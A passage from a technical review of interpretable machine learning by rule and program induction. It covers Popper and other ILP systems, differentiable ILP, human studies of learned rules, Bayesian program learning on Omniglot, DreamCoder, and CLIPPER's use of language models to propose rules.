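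Cropper and Morel illustrate this with the task of finding the last letter of a word. The positive examples are that the last letter of "laura" is *a* and the last letter of "penelope" is *e*. The negative examples are that the last letter of "emma" is *m* and the last letter of "james" is *e*. The background knowledge defines the head of a list (its first element), its tail (everything after the head), its reverse and the empty list. For simplicity, the language contains only eight programs:

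| Program, in words | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| The first letter | Tested; too specific |
| The first letter, if the word is empty | Pruned after the first test |
| The first letter, if it is also the last | Pruned after the first test |
| The second letter | Tested; too general |
| The second letter or the last | Pruned after the second test |
| The second letter or the third | Pruned after the second test |
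| The first letter of the reversed word | Tested; returned |
| The second-to-last letter, or the last letter of the tail | Never tested |

Popper begins with "the first letter", which gives *l* for "laura" and *p* for "penelope". This program is too specific because it entails neither positive example. Adding conditions to a rule can't make it entail more, so Popper prunes every program that adds conditions to this one without testing it. Next it tries "the second letter", which correctly gives *a* for "laura" and *e* for "penelope", but wrongly gives *m* for "emma". This program is too general, and adding rules to it can't remove anything it already entails, so Popper prunes every program that contains this rule alongside others. The third candidate reverses the word and takes the first letter, and it passes.

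Popper needed three tests to search eight programs, and it avoids more tests when the language is larger. In two of Cropper and Morel's experiments, the languages contained about 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ possible rules. Popper tries shorter programs first, partly because they rule out more programs when they fail (*Learning logic programs by explaining their failures*, 2021). This order also guarantees that it returns one of the shortest programs in the language that fit the examples. Like the proofs for optimal trees, the guarantee depends on the language and the examples. If the examples had not included the word "emma", "the second letter" would have been among the shortest programs that fit.

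### Earlier systems

Michalski's AQ algorithm of 1969 learned rules one at a time, as RIPPER does. This method is called covering, and several well-known ILP systems also use it. FOIL, which Quinlan published in 1990 as an extension of ID3 to first-order rules, starts with a rule that covers everything and adds conditions to exclude negative examples. Muggleton, who founded ILP as a field in 1991, introduced Progol in 1995. Progol picks a positive example that no rule covers yet and builds the most specific rule that entails it. For a train, this rule would list everything that B implies about the train and its cars. Progol then searches among more general versions of that rule.

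Covering is fast but has trouble with recursion, in which a definition refers to itself. Cropper and Dumančić show that a learner without "reverse" in its background knowledge can still define the last letter with two rules. The first rule covers one-letter words, whose only letter is also the last. The second gives a longer word the same last letter as its tail, so it finds the last letter of "laura" by finding the last letter of "aura", then "ura", and so on. A system that learns one rule at a time can't detect that the second rule is useful unless the examples include those shorter words. Popper avoids the problem by testing whole programs, as does Metagol, a system from Muggleton's group. Metagol builds programs from templates called metarules, such as P(A, B) :- Q(A, C), R(C, B), and must find which predicates P, Q and R stand for.

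### Inventing a predicate

Suppose a learner has facts about who is whose mother and father, and examples of grandparents. Using only those two predicates, it needs four rules, one each for the mother's mother, the mother's father, the father's mother and the father's father. A shorter program defines a predicate that was not in the input:

```
grandparent(X, Y) :- inv(X, Z), inv(Z, Y).
inv(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
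inv(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
```

"inv" is the predicate a person would call "parent". Metagol finds programs with invented predicates like this by trying smaller programs first and allowing more new predicate symbols as the size limit rises. If the examples include all four kinds of grandparent, no program of one or two rules fits them. At three rules, the definition with "inv" fits the examples, while the four-way definition is still over the limit. *Learning higher-order logic programs* (2019) reports that Metagol's method invented this predicate while learning "grandparent", whereas FOIL and Progol can't invent predicates.

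Defining great-grandparents takes eight rules without the new predicate and three with it, and each further generation doubles the first number but leaves the second unchanged. With recursion, two rules about "inv" define ancestors at any distance: X is an ancestor of Y if inv(X, Y), or if inv(X, Z) and Z is an ancestor of Y. According to *Turning 30* (2020), shorter programs also reduce the number of examples a learner needs.

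Brevity doesn't determine which predicate the learner invents. Defining "inv" as "is a child of" gives a program just as short as defining it as "is a parent of", because X is a grandparent of Y if some Z is a child of X and Y is a child of Z. Which definition Metagol returns depends on its metarules. Either way, the invented predicate lacks a meaningful name, as *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) discusses, and such predicates may not match concepts that people use. In *ADVENT* (2026), a language model instead proposes named predicates, and Prolog checks how they behave on the examples.

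### Scale and noise

Even a small vocabulary allows an enormous number of programs. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, consider eight predicates for lists and numbers. With at most four variables and four predicates in a rule, there are at least 3,183,545 possible rules, and any set of them is a possible program.

Many of these rules are pointless whatever the learner is trying to define. No number is both odd and even, so a rule that requires both never applies. A rule that requires a number to be odd and an integer has an unnecessary condition, like the redundant paths in decision trees. Cropper and colleagues' program, SHRINKER, finds such rules from the background knowledge alone and removes them before Popper starts. With ten seconds of preprocessing, it significantly reduced Popper's learning time on 178 of 419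 tasks, by 20 minutes on average, and increased it on 18, by about a second. These figures understate the gains because the researchers stopped each run after an hour. In a separate test with a 24-hour limit, learning one rule of a game took 33 seconds instead of ten hours. Accuracy rose on 15 tasks and fell on 24, mainly because some of the shortened programs needed a form of rule that Popper doesn't allow.

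SHRINKER assumes that the background knowledge contains no errors, and it can't handle an infinite set of facts. Somebody also has to choose the vocabulary. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses Popper to learn rules for tasks from demonstrations. Learning a single program for a whole task would have required too large a search, so the user lists smaller targets in order, and Popper can use the rules for earlier targets when it learns later ones. This makes the search feasible, but it means that the user supplies part of the structure.

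Errors in the examples are a more basic problem, since the strict definition of ILP allows no exceptions. Suppose someone mistakenly lists "the last letter of 'emma' is *a*" as a negative example. Popper would reject the correct program as too general, along with every program that contains it, and none of the eight programs would remain. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) modifies Popper to relax this pruning and keep the best program found so far.

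Another remedy is to penalize errors as well as length. In 2024 Céline Hocquette and colleagues gave Popper a score that adds the size of a program to the number of examples it gets wrong. In Michie's competition, the short-closed-car rule contains four predicates, including "eastbound", and gets two of the 20 trains wrong, so it scores 6. If the language has predicates for "four cars" and "circular load", the readers' addition needs another four predicates. The longer program makes no errors but scores 8, so the learner would treat the two trains as exceptions. The addition would be worthwhile only if it accounted for more than four trains. Some systems let the user set a different penalty for each example. *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* (2026) uses one of these, FastLAS2, which is also suited to learning rules whose conclusions new facts can overturn.

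### Learning rules by gradient descent

*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) replaced the search through programs with the kind of training used for neural networks. Its system, ∂ILP, generates candidate rules from templates and gives each one an adjustable weight. It applies all the candidates to the facts at once, in proportion to their weights, so a conclusion such as grandparent(ann, bob) gets a value between 0 and 1 instead of "true" or "false". Training compares these values with the labels, 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, and gradually changes the weights to reduce the negative log-likelihood.

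A simplified case shows why ∂ILP tolerates noisy labels. Suppose a group of examples follows from only one candidate rule, so that the predicted value for each example equals the rule's weight *w*. If all the labels are 1, the loss −log *w* falls as *w* approaches 1. If one label in ten is wrong, the average loss is −0.9 log *w* − 0.1 log(1 − *w*), which is lowest at *w* = 0.9. The wrong labels reduce the rule's weight slightly, whereas in Popper's original search they would eliminate the rule. Because every step is differentiable, ∂ILP can also be trained together with a neural network that turns images into facts.

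To get a readable program, a user keeps the rules with the largest weights. If those weights are well below 1, the readable program only approximates the trained model and may give different results in some cases. ∂ILP also has a narrower language than Popper. According to Cropper and Morel's comparison, it needs templates from the user and can't use background rules about infinite domains such as lists of any length.

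Recent systems remove some of these limits. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) replaces the templates with an attention mechanism that learns how much each predicate should count in a rule. It recovered correct rules more reliably than earlier differentiable methods and tolerated moderate label noise. *GLIDR* (2025) learns rules whose conditions form branches and loops instead of a single chain. One of its rules, from a medical dataset, predicts that X is a result of Y if X is a result of A, A co-occurs with B, and both A and B are results of Y. Each rule in the paper's sample did well on validation data against seven competing definitions, so the medical rule is one choice among several. The method remains slow on large datasets, and the paper describes training on one with 123,182 entities as impractical.

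*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) removes the need to train on each new problem. A pretrained network receives a dataset, calculates statistics such as how often each feature is true in each class, and outputs a rule made of "and", "or" and "not". However, each example is a complete row of yes-or-no values, so the model could use the short-closed-car rule on the trains only if someone had already made a column for it. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) keeps the relations. It uses Popper to learn which pairs of relations combine into which others, as "mother of" and "father of" combine into a kind of grandparent, and then uses the resulting table to check a language model's reasoning steps.

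### Do people learn from the rules?

Logic programs are readable in principle, but a rule might be too long or abstract to be useful to a person. Muggleton and colleagues examined this in two experiments in 2016, the second of which tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion.

The first study tested 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog. They saw a family tree and programs for four relations, including "grandparent" and "ancestor", and answered seven questions about each. Every program used the name *p* for the target relation. The rules used the names "mother" and "father" for some students and *q1* and *q2* for others. Two of each student's four programs also used an invented predicate, *p1*, for "parent".

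Familiar names made the programs easier to understand, but the invented predicate generally didn't. It came closest to helping with great-grandparents, where it reduces eight rules to three. Even there, the benefit appeared only among students who saw meaningless names and had to name the relation after answering the questions, and it could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). Students who correctly identified "ancestor" averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. But asking students to think of a name first didn't improve their answers, so a correct name may reflect understanding rather than cause it.

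In the second experiment, 43 students worked on fictitious chemistry that secretly had the same structure as the grandparent problem. Twenty-two of them tried to work out from examples which reactions were exothermic (releasing heat), and only one found the rule. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, then 5.24 after seeing the rules Metagol had learned from the same examples. Practice might explain some of the improvement, but the students who saw the rules without attempting the task first averaged 4.33. All 43 students could already read Prolog, so the result may not extend to people who can't.

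Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that learned rules can also make people worse at a task. Three trials with noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, partly because most adults already played well, so the team disguised the game as the Island Game. Players occupy nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. An ILP system learned rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule is to create two pairs while leaving the opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty.

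Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine more with the correct answers shown, and then answered another 15. During training, one group also saw explanations in words and pictures based on the learned rules. The main analysis covered 58 online participants, 29 in each group, who had middling scores on the first 15 questions. On positions winnable in two moves, the group that saw explanations did better than the other group (p = 0.028). The groups did not differ on positions winnable in one move. On positions winnable in three moves, the performance of the group that saw explanations fell (p = 0.005).

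Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window". A rule does harm if it is too complex for the learner to absorb, and it doesn't help if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem directly. The three-move strategy takes seven rules when written out in full, but participants' descriptions suggested that they could manage about two, or four in a small group of students. The theory fits the results, but the team estimated these limits from the same participants whose scores it was meant to explain. It needs a test in which researchers set the limit beforehand. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) examines one possible remedy, which is to teach complex rules in stages.

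For the Island Game, people had to write templates by hand to turn the learned rules into explanations. In 2025 Muggleton, Ai and colleagues tested whether language models could do this instead. An ILP system learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that divides the possible locations most evenly, which is also the test with the highest information gain. Several language models then explained this strategy in plain English. Three models, including two that had helped to write the explanations, rated them above the hand-written templates from earlier studies.

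People's test results did not match the judges' ratings of the explanations. Of 144 participants, 40 learned without explanations, 62 with the language models' explanations and 42 with short ones by experts. The groups' scores did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related problems, a blocked water system and a search through an ordered list. The researchers also analyzed the 56 people who had done well on their first question. Among them, those with the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those with none, while the language models' explanations gave no advantage. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. They suggest that the experts' explanations worked better because they were brief and stated only the central rule, and that the judges did not mark down the language models' explanations for being longer.

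## Classifying by inferring the program that generated an example

The rules that Popper and Metagol learn distinguish members of a class from everything else. The short-closed-car rule does this for eastbound trains, but nobody could use it to draw a typical one, because it doesn't specify how many cars a train has or what they carry. Another approach is to look for a program that produces members of each class, then assign a new case to the class whose program most likely produced it. This is a form of program induction, the search for a program that reproduces or generates observed data.

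Bayes' rule ranks the candidate programs:

P(program | data) ∝ P(program) × P(data | program).

The first factor on the right is the prior, which usually favours short programs. The second is the likelihood, the probability that the program would produce exactly these data. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum,

−log₂ P(program) − log₂ P(data | program),

and the best program is the one with the lowest total. An efficient code uses −log₂ *p* bits for something with probability *p*. The total is therefore the length of a message that first states the program and then fills in whatever the program leaves open. A program that allows any data at all is short, but the rest of the message is long. A program that lists the data leaves nothing to fill in, but it is as long as the data. The scores for sparse trees, which add a penalty for each leaf to the error, make a similar trade-off.

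### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum applied this reasoning to very small programs. Each program returns "yes" or "no" for any whole number from 1 to 100. A learner sees a few numbers drawn at random from those that get a "yes", and has to guess which other numbers do.

Suppose the numbers are 16, 8, 2 and 64, from a range of 1 to 100. "Even numbers" and "powers of two" both fit all four. But if the examples are random members of the concept, a concept with |*h*| members produces any particular series of *n* examples with probability 1/|*h*|ⁿ. There are six powers of two in the range, leaving out 1, so their likelihood is 1/6⁴, or 1 in 1,296. There are 50 even numbers, so their likelihood is 1/50⁴, or 1 in 6,250,000. Before considering priors, the data therefore favour "powers of two" by (50/6)⁴, about 4,800 to 1, because four random even numbers would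 rarely all be powers of two. After the first example alone, the ratio is only about 8 to 1.

The calculation depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone had picked the four numbers first and then asked the program about each, both hypotheses would predict four "yes" answers with certainty, and the data would not favour either. The same applies to a discriminative learner, because it models only the labels given the examples.

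Maximizing likelihood alone would favor an even narrower concept, "powers of two except 4 and 32". Because it has four members instead of six, it makes the data about five times as probable ((6/4)⁴), which shortens the second part of the message by 2.3 bits. But there are 15 ways to leave out two of the six powers, so stating which two takes at least 3.9 bits, and the whole message gets longer. If there were seven random examples and none were 4 or 32, the second part would shrink by 4.1 bits, and including the exception might start to shorten the whole message.

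Tenenbaum's model excludes such concepts from its hypotheses. Its 5,083 hypotheses are simple mathematical properties, such as "prime" or "multiple of ten", and all intervals of consecutive numbers. The mathematical properties share half the prior probability equally, so "even" and "powers of two" have the same prior. To predict whether the program accepts a new number, the model adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it.

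Eight people played the game and rated 30 test numbers. When 16 was the only example, they gave most numbers similar ratings, though they rated 8 a little higher than 9. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple mathematical rule, their ratings fell with distance from the examples. The model reproduced all three patterns, with an R² of 0.91. A version without the size calculation reached 0.74, and one that always chose the smallest matching concept reached 0.47. The sample was tiny and the model had two adjustable parameters, but Tenenbaum found similar results in a word-learning task with photographs.

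### A program for a handwritten character

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, used the same approach for handwriting. They collected Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, with a record of the pen's movements as well as the finished images. Their method, Bayesian program learning (BPL), represents a character as a short program for drawing it. The full generative process has five steps:

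1. Choose the number of strokes, and the number of pieces in each. A stroke lasts from pressing the pen down to lifting it, and brief pauses divide it into pieces.
2. Build each stroke from a stock of basic pen movements, where the probability of each movement depends on the one before. Then choose the exact curve and size of each piece.
3. Choose how the strokes relate. A stroke may start in a place of its own, at the beginning or end of an earlier stroke, or somewhere along one.
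4. To make one drawing, add motor noise, meaning small random changes to the curves and sizes. Fix the exact starting points, and stretch or tilt the whole character.
5. Lay ink along the pen's path to produce a black-and-white image.

The first three steps create a character ψ, and the last two create a pen path θ and an image *I*. The probability of all three together is

P(ψ) · P(θ | ψ) · P(*I* | θ).

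Lake and colleagues estimated the probabilities for these steps from the pen recordings of 964 characters in 30 alphabets. They tested BPL on other alphabets, giving it only images.

Given one image of a new character, BPL infers how it was drawn. It quickly proposes many ways to divide the ink into strokes, refines the most promising and keeps the best as programs for drawing the character. To decide whether a second image shows the same character, it refits those programs to the second image, allowing for motor noise, and calculates log P(second image | first image). The score is high only if the same strokes and relations could produce both images with no more variation than is normal between drawings of one character. In one example from the paper, another drawing of the same character scored −646, while drawings of two other characters scored −1,276 and −1,794.

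A person can read the program BPL infers as a sequence of pen strokes, but nobody could carry out the search or the probability calculation by hand, so BPL is not an interpretable classifier in the sense used here. It still differs from an opaque classifier with an explanation added afterwards, because the strokes are part of the computation that produces the label.

In the main test, people and models saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. Forty people averaged a 4.5% error rate. They answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate, so they could probably have done better. The table gives the models' error rates after training on the usual 30 alphabets and on each of two smaller sets of five, which are closer to most people's experience. The result for the prototypical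 network, which assigns an image to the class with the most similar average example, comes from a later test.

| Model | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3%, 4.0% |
| Siamese network, with extra distorted images | 8.0% | not reported |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0%, 22.3% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.8%, 29.3% |
| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% | not reported |

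BPL's error rose to 14.0% when Lake and colleagues allowed it only one stroke per character, and to 11.0% when they removed what it had learned about how drawings of a character vary. Both parts of the generative process therefore helped it recognise characters.

Error rates measure only the recovery of labels. Lake and colleagues also asked judges to tell BPL's drawings from people's. When judges saw sets of finished drawings of a new character, they identified BPL's 52% of the time, close to chance. When they saw films of the drawing process, they were right 59% of the time, and 71% when BPL drew with random stroke orders and directions. The films are better evidence that BPL recovers structure because judges could see the movements as well as the result. The results show that BPL's movements are close to people's but not the same.

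BPL's designers built in the pen, the strokes and the relations, and the recordings supplied the typical movements. BPL therefore did not discover from images that a pen produces characters. It infers only which program of a known kind generated a particular image. It also misses patterns that people see, such as symmetry, parallel lines and the optional crossbar of a 7.

### Omniglot since 2015

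Later error rates are hard to compare with BPL's because researchers changed the task. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) found that many new networks had to distinguish characters from different alphabets, which look less alike. These networks also trained on 4,800 classes instead of 964, after their developers had rotated each character to make three more. A prototypical network had an error rate of 4.0% on this version and 13.7% when Lake and colleagues retrained it for the original task.

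The lowest error rate for a network on the original task was 7.3%. Another network, trained on rotated and distorted characters, reached 1.5% on characters from the same alphabet, better than both people and BPL. Such training is a fair way to improve a classifier, but it makes the network less useful as a model of human learning, since few people have seen even 30 alphabets.

*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) noted that most published work used the easier task with mixed alphabets. The task still varies between papers. *Where to Bind Matters* (2026) pools all the characters and splits them at random, with 1,298 for training. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) cites a 2022 network with 98.7% accuracy at choosing among 20 characters given one example of each, and its own network is less accurate. Neither 2026 paper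 provides a like-for-like comparison with BPL's 3.3% error rate.

Neural networks can now recognise new characters very well without inferring a program. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) credit this to metalearning, which trains a network on many small learning problems to improve how it learns from a few examples. Lake, who had led the work on BPL, came to accept that such networks often outperform hand-designed learning algorithms on Omniglot. The networks still need many background characters for training, and a network trained only to classify characters cannot draw them.

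In *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, Zou and Kurtz (2024) tried to do both tasks without any background characters. Their method covers the ink of a single image with about ten overlapping Gaussian clusters, and compares two characters by how well their clusters overlap. It chose correctly among 20 characters from the same alphabet 71.0% of the time, far below BPL. For drawing, it trains a small network on many variations of the clusters and thins the output into lines. Twenty judges could tell the results from people's drawings only 52% of the time, the same as for BPL's finished drawings.

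Zou and Kurtz's method does not model a pen, stroke order or relations between strokes, yet its drawings also pass for human. A model can therefore produce convincing examples of a class without recovering how people make them, which weakens one argument for BPL.

### Building a library of functions

BPL depends on a vocabulary of strokes that its designers chose. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) introduced a system that extends its own vocabulary as it solves problems. The system starts with a small programming language and a set of tasks, such as lists of numbers paired with their sorted versions. It then repeats three phases.

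In the wake phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network estimates from each task's examples which functions the solution is likely to use, and DreamCoder tries the most probable programs first.

In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for code that several solutions share and adds it to a library as a new function. Suppose a ten-symbol fragment appears in six programs. Writing it out each time takes 60 symbols. Making it a library function takes 16, with ten for the definition and one for each use. If only one program used the fragment, making it a function would add a symbol. DreamCoder chooses the functions that give the shortest total description of the library and the programs rewritten to use it.

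Shared code may not be visible until programs are rewritten. In one example, a program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. Both can be rewritten to use a function that applies any given operation to each element, which programmers call "map". DreamCoder can rewrite these programs in about 10¹⁴ ways within its limits, and it stores them in a compact form that it can search in minutes.

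In the dreaming phase, DreamCoder trains the neural network. Half the training tasks are ones it has already solved. It makes the rest by running random programs built from the library and then solving the resulting problems, which gives the network far more training data than the 100 to 200 tasks DreamCoder usually starts with.

The two kinds of learning make the search shorter in different ways. Its cost grows roughly as

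breadth^depth,

where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of plausible functions at each step. With ten plausible functions, a program of 32 calls takes about 10³² attempts. If a library reduces the program to five calls but doubles the number of plausible functions, the search takes 20⁵, or 3.2 million attempts. The neural network then reduces the breadth again.

DreamCoder learned to sort lists by building on functions it had already learned. It first learned a function that keeps the elements of a list that pass a test. It used that function to write one that finds the largest element, then one that finds the *n*th largest. Finally, it sorted a list by taking the *n*th largest element for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The finished program contains five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Without the learned functions, the same program contains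 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

DreamCoder also improved on standard text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." Given ten minutes for each of 108 tasks, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% after. Some of its programs are generative in the same sense as Tenenbaum's number concepts. From prices such as $5.70, $2.80 and $7.60, it inferred a pattern that produced $2.40 and $3.30. One could classify a new string by asking whether this program or one for telephone numbers was more likely to have produced it.

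In another experiment, DreamCoder learned 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It first built functions for vectors, then one for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. A physicist would recognise these steps. But the data were numerical examples generated from the equations, so somebody had already chosen the relevant quantities. This made the task much easier than discovering a law from observations of the world.

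Later systems changed parts of the method. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) introduced Stitch, whose libraries usually shorten programs as much as DreamCoder's do, and often more. *LILO* (2023) uses a language model to write the programs and a separate symbolic method to compress them, because the language models of the time were better at writing programs than compressing them. LILO also documents the functions it learns, which makes them easier to understand. In the first example in *babble* (2022), a library of one function shrinks a set of drawing programs from 208 symbols to 72. The function draws a regular polygon of any size, but it is named "f0", so a reader has to work out what it does, as with Metagol's invented predicates.

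### Whether short programs are readable and true

Program length depends on the language. Suppose a language has a single word for the set {2, 8, 16, 64} and none for the powers of two. "Powers of two" then becomes the longer expression "that set, or 4, or 32", and a learner that prefers short programs will choose the narrow concept. For general-purpose languages, a theorem limits this effect. The shortest program in one language can be longer than the shortest in another by at most a constant, because a program in the first language can include an interpreter for the second. But an interpreter may take thousands of bits, so the choice of language can outweigh the evidence when there is little data. The four numbers in Tenenbaum's example supply only about 12 bits of evidence for "powers of two" over "even".

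Designers usually choose a language in which the expected answers are short. BPL's language has strokes, and DreamCoder's usually has functions for lists or drawing. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey, notes that a specialised language makes learning more efficient, but also less flexible than human learning, which works across many subjects. DreamCoder can also start with only a few basic operations from the programming language Lisp. From these it learned to solve 20 introductory programming problems and rebuilt much of a modern programmer's toolkit, but this took about a year of computer time. Ellis and colleagues concluded that learning so much from so little is unlikely to be the best approach.

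Even in a suitable language, a learner can rarely verify that it has found the shortest program. No algorithm can calculate the length of the shortest program for every dataset. BPL keeps only a few candidate programs for each image, and DreamCoder adds functions to its library one at a time. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) proves that choosing even the single most useful library function is NP-complete. Popper can guarantee the shortest program only because its language is much more limited.

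Even if a learner found the shortest program that produces a sample, that program could misrepresent the process, because it may omit a part that the sample didn't reveal. Brevity is a reason to prefer one program before further evidence arrives, but recovering the process requires stronger assumptions.

A short program isn't necessarily readable either. DreamCoder's sorting program is easy to follow because its five calls use functions that a person can learn one at a time. Ellis and colleagues call the equivalent 32-call version "long and cryptic". But the five-call version is shorter partly because some of its code is in the library, and a reader who doesn't know the library has to read that too.

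*An introduction to modular induction*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a shortest program could be even harder to understand than a neural network. Its example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that makes predictions using every program that fits the observations, giving shorter programs more weight. These programs can include other programs, interpreters and data in any format, so nothing ensures that one part stands for "tree" and another for "leaf". According to the post, searching over programs in Python, a language designed for people to read, probably wouldn't do much better.

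The post then tries to get separate concepts by changing what the search minimises. Let K(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*, and K(*x* | *y*) the length of the shortest program that does so when given *y*. To describe a world full of oak trees, one might store a prototype *P* and then only the differences between it and each tree, *I*₁, *I*₂ and so on. Apart from a small cost for recording where each tree stands, the total is

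K(*P*) + K(*I*₁ | *P*) + K(*I*₂ | *P*) + …

A single program that generates everything can share code among all its parts, so dividing it into separate programs can only add length, apart from small technical terms. The shortest overall description therefore treats the whole world as one prototype with one instance. It contains no separate concept of an oak, although the hope was that it would include a prototype oak.

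Limiting the size of each function seems to prevent this, because complicated objects would then have to be built from simpler ones, as in DreamCoder's library. But the post points out that one function, or a few small ones together, could interpret a programming language. The single large program would then return as the interpreter's input, which the size limit doesn't cover. Limiting inputs too would make it impossible to describe anything complicated that can't be divided into independent parts. The post leaves the problem unsolved. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics*, an earlier post by the same writer, warns that fixing the format in advance and assigning meanings to its parts isn't easy either.

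One reader replied that the most efficient program would have to reuse code, so anyone who examined it closely enough would find something like modules inside. This is plausible, since DreamCoder's functions come from reusing code to save space. But the reused pieces don't have to match human concepts to save space, and people designed DreamCoder's starting language and tasks. Both sides are discussing ideal programs that nobody can compute, so experiments with smaller systems can only test the idea indirectly.

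Hernandez Cano and colleagues ran one such test by comparing the functions people save with those compression would select. Sixty participants built patterns on a ten-by-ten grid from basic shapes and operations, and could save any intermediate pattern to reuse later. In one experiment, each new pattern extended an earlier one, so compressing past solutions was a good strategy. In the other, every group of four patterns shared a hidden component, so it helped to anticipate what the coming patterns would have in common.

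People's choices reflected how the tasks were generated. The researchers conclude that people save what they expect to need, and that neither compressing past solutions nor having a language model write programs explains this. If that holds beyond grid patterns, the library that gives the shortest description of past data may differ from the one a person would build, even when both solve the same problems.

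## Rules and programs written by language models

BPL and DreamCoder search languages that their designers built for particular kinds of task. A general-purpose language such as Python can express far more models, too many for an ordinary search. A language model trained on text and code can instead search by proposing short programs that are likely to be relevant, given a few cases and the names of their features.

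Most systems that use language models this way run the same loop. The model receives some labelled cases and proposes a rule or program. Ordinary code then runs the proposal on the data and scores it, and the errors shape the next request. The language model does the job that greedy splitting does in CART. If the language model is not used after learning, a person can read and apply the resulting classifier like any other.

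### One rule at a time

In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) built CLIPPER by replacing one step of the rule learner SLIPPER. William Cohen and Yoram Singer published SLIPPER in 1999 as a successor to RIPPER.

SLIPPER gives every training case a weight, and the weights always add up to one. In each round it looks for a rule *r* that returns 1 for the cases it covers and 0 for the rest. Let *p* be the total weight of the positive cases that the rule covers, and *q* the total weight of the negative ones. The rule's own weight is

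α = ½ log((*p* + ε)/(*q* + ε)),

where ε = 1/(2*n*) for *n* training cases. The small constant ε keeps α finite when a rule covers no negative cases. SLIPPER then updates the weight *D*(*i*) of each case *i*, whose label *y*ᵢ is 1 or −1:

*D*(*i*) ← *D*(*i*) · exp(−*y*ᵢ α *r*(*x*ᵢ)) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the weights add up to one again. Cases outside the rule keep their weights apart from this rescaling.

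Suppose half of 100 patients have flu, and a rule covers 20 patients with flu and five without. Then *p* = 0.20, *q* = 0.05 and ε = 0.005, so α = ½ log(0.205/0.055) = 0.66. Before rescaling, the update multiplies the weights of the 20 flu patients by 0.52 and those of the five others by 1.93. Each group then has a total weight of about 0.10. The same rule would gain almost nothing in the next round, so the search has to find one that covers a different set of patients.

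Every rule counts toward the positive class, and a constant counts toward the negative one. SLIPPER keeps a rule only if it separates the classes better than adjusting the constant again would. To classify a new patient, a person adds the constant to the weights of the rules that cover the patient and predicts flu if the total is above zero.

Like RIPPER, SLIPPER grows and prunes each rule by discrete search, but its search roughly maximises √*p* − √*q*. CLIPPER replaces only this search. It draws up to 100 training cases, favouring those with large weights, and puts them in a table with their labels, weights and feature names. It asks a language model for one Python function that joins several conditions with "and" and picks out a meaningful cluster of positive cases. Ordinary code then computes *p*, *q* and α on all the training data, and either keeps the rule or adjusts the constant.

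Two additions give the model information about cases outside its sample. With coverage queries, it can submit up to six candidate conditions per rule and receive their *p* and *q* on the full training set. With hints, the prompt also lists the best single condition that SLIPPER's search found for each feature.

In one run, the task was to predict which Americans earn more than $50,000 a year. The language model used four coverage queries and returned a rule for married people aged 30 or over who have at least a bachelor's degree and work at least 40 hours a week. The age condition was useful because it reduced *q* from 0.021 to 0.016 without reducing *p*. But the model had also tested the single condition "capital gains above $7,000", for which *p* was 0.100 and *q* was zero. That condition separated the classes better, scoring 0.32 on SLIPPER's measure against 0.25 for the longer rule, but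 the model chose the rule that reads like a description of well-paid people.

### Results on tables and text

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on eight tables, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive language model. The tasks were to predict income, responses to bank marketing, college attendance, reoffending (from the COMPAS records), loan repayment, stroke, telephone customer loss and drinking water safety. The average error rates below, in percent, exclude the college table because it is small.

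| Method | 100 cases | 250 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER with coverage queries | 24.8 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| CLIPPER with hints | 25.1 | 23.2 | 22.3 | 21.7 | 21.6 |
| Language model, whole classifier in one request | 25.4 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.2 |
| SLIPPER, searching all training cases | 26.2 | 23.9 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 21.3 |

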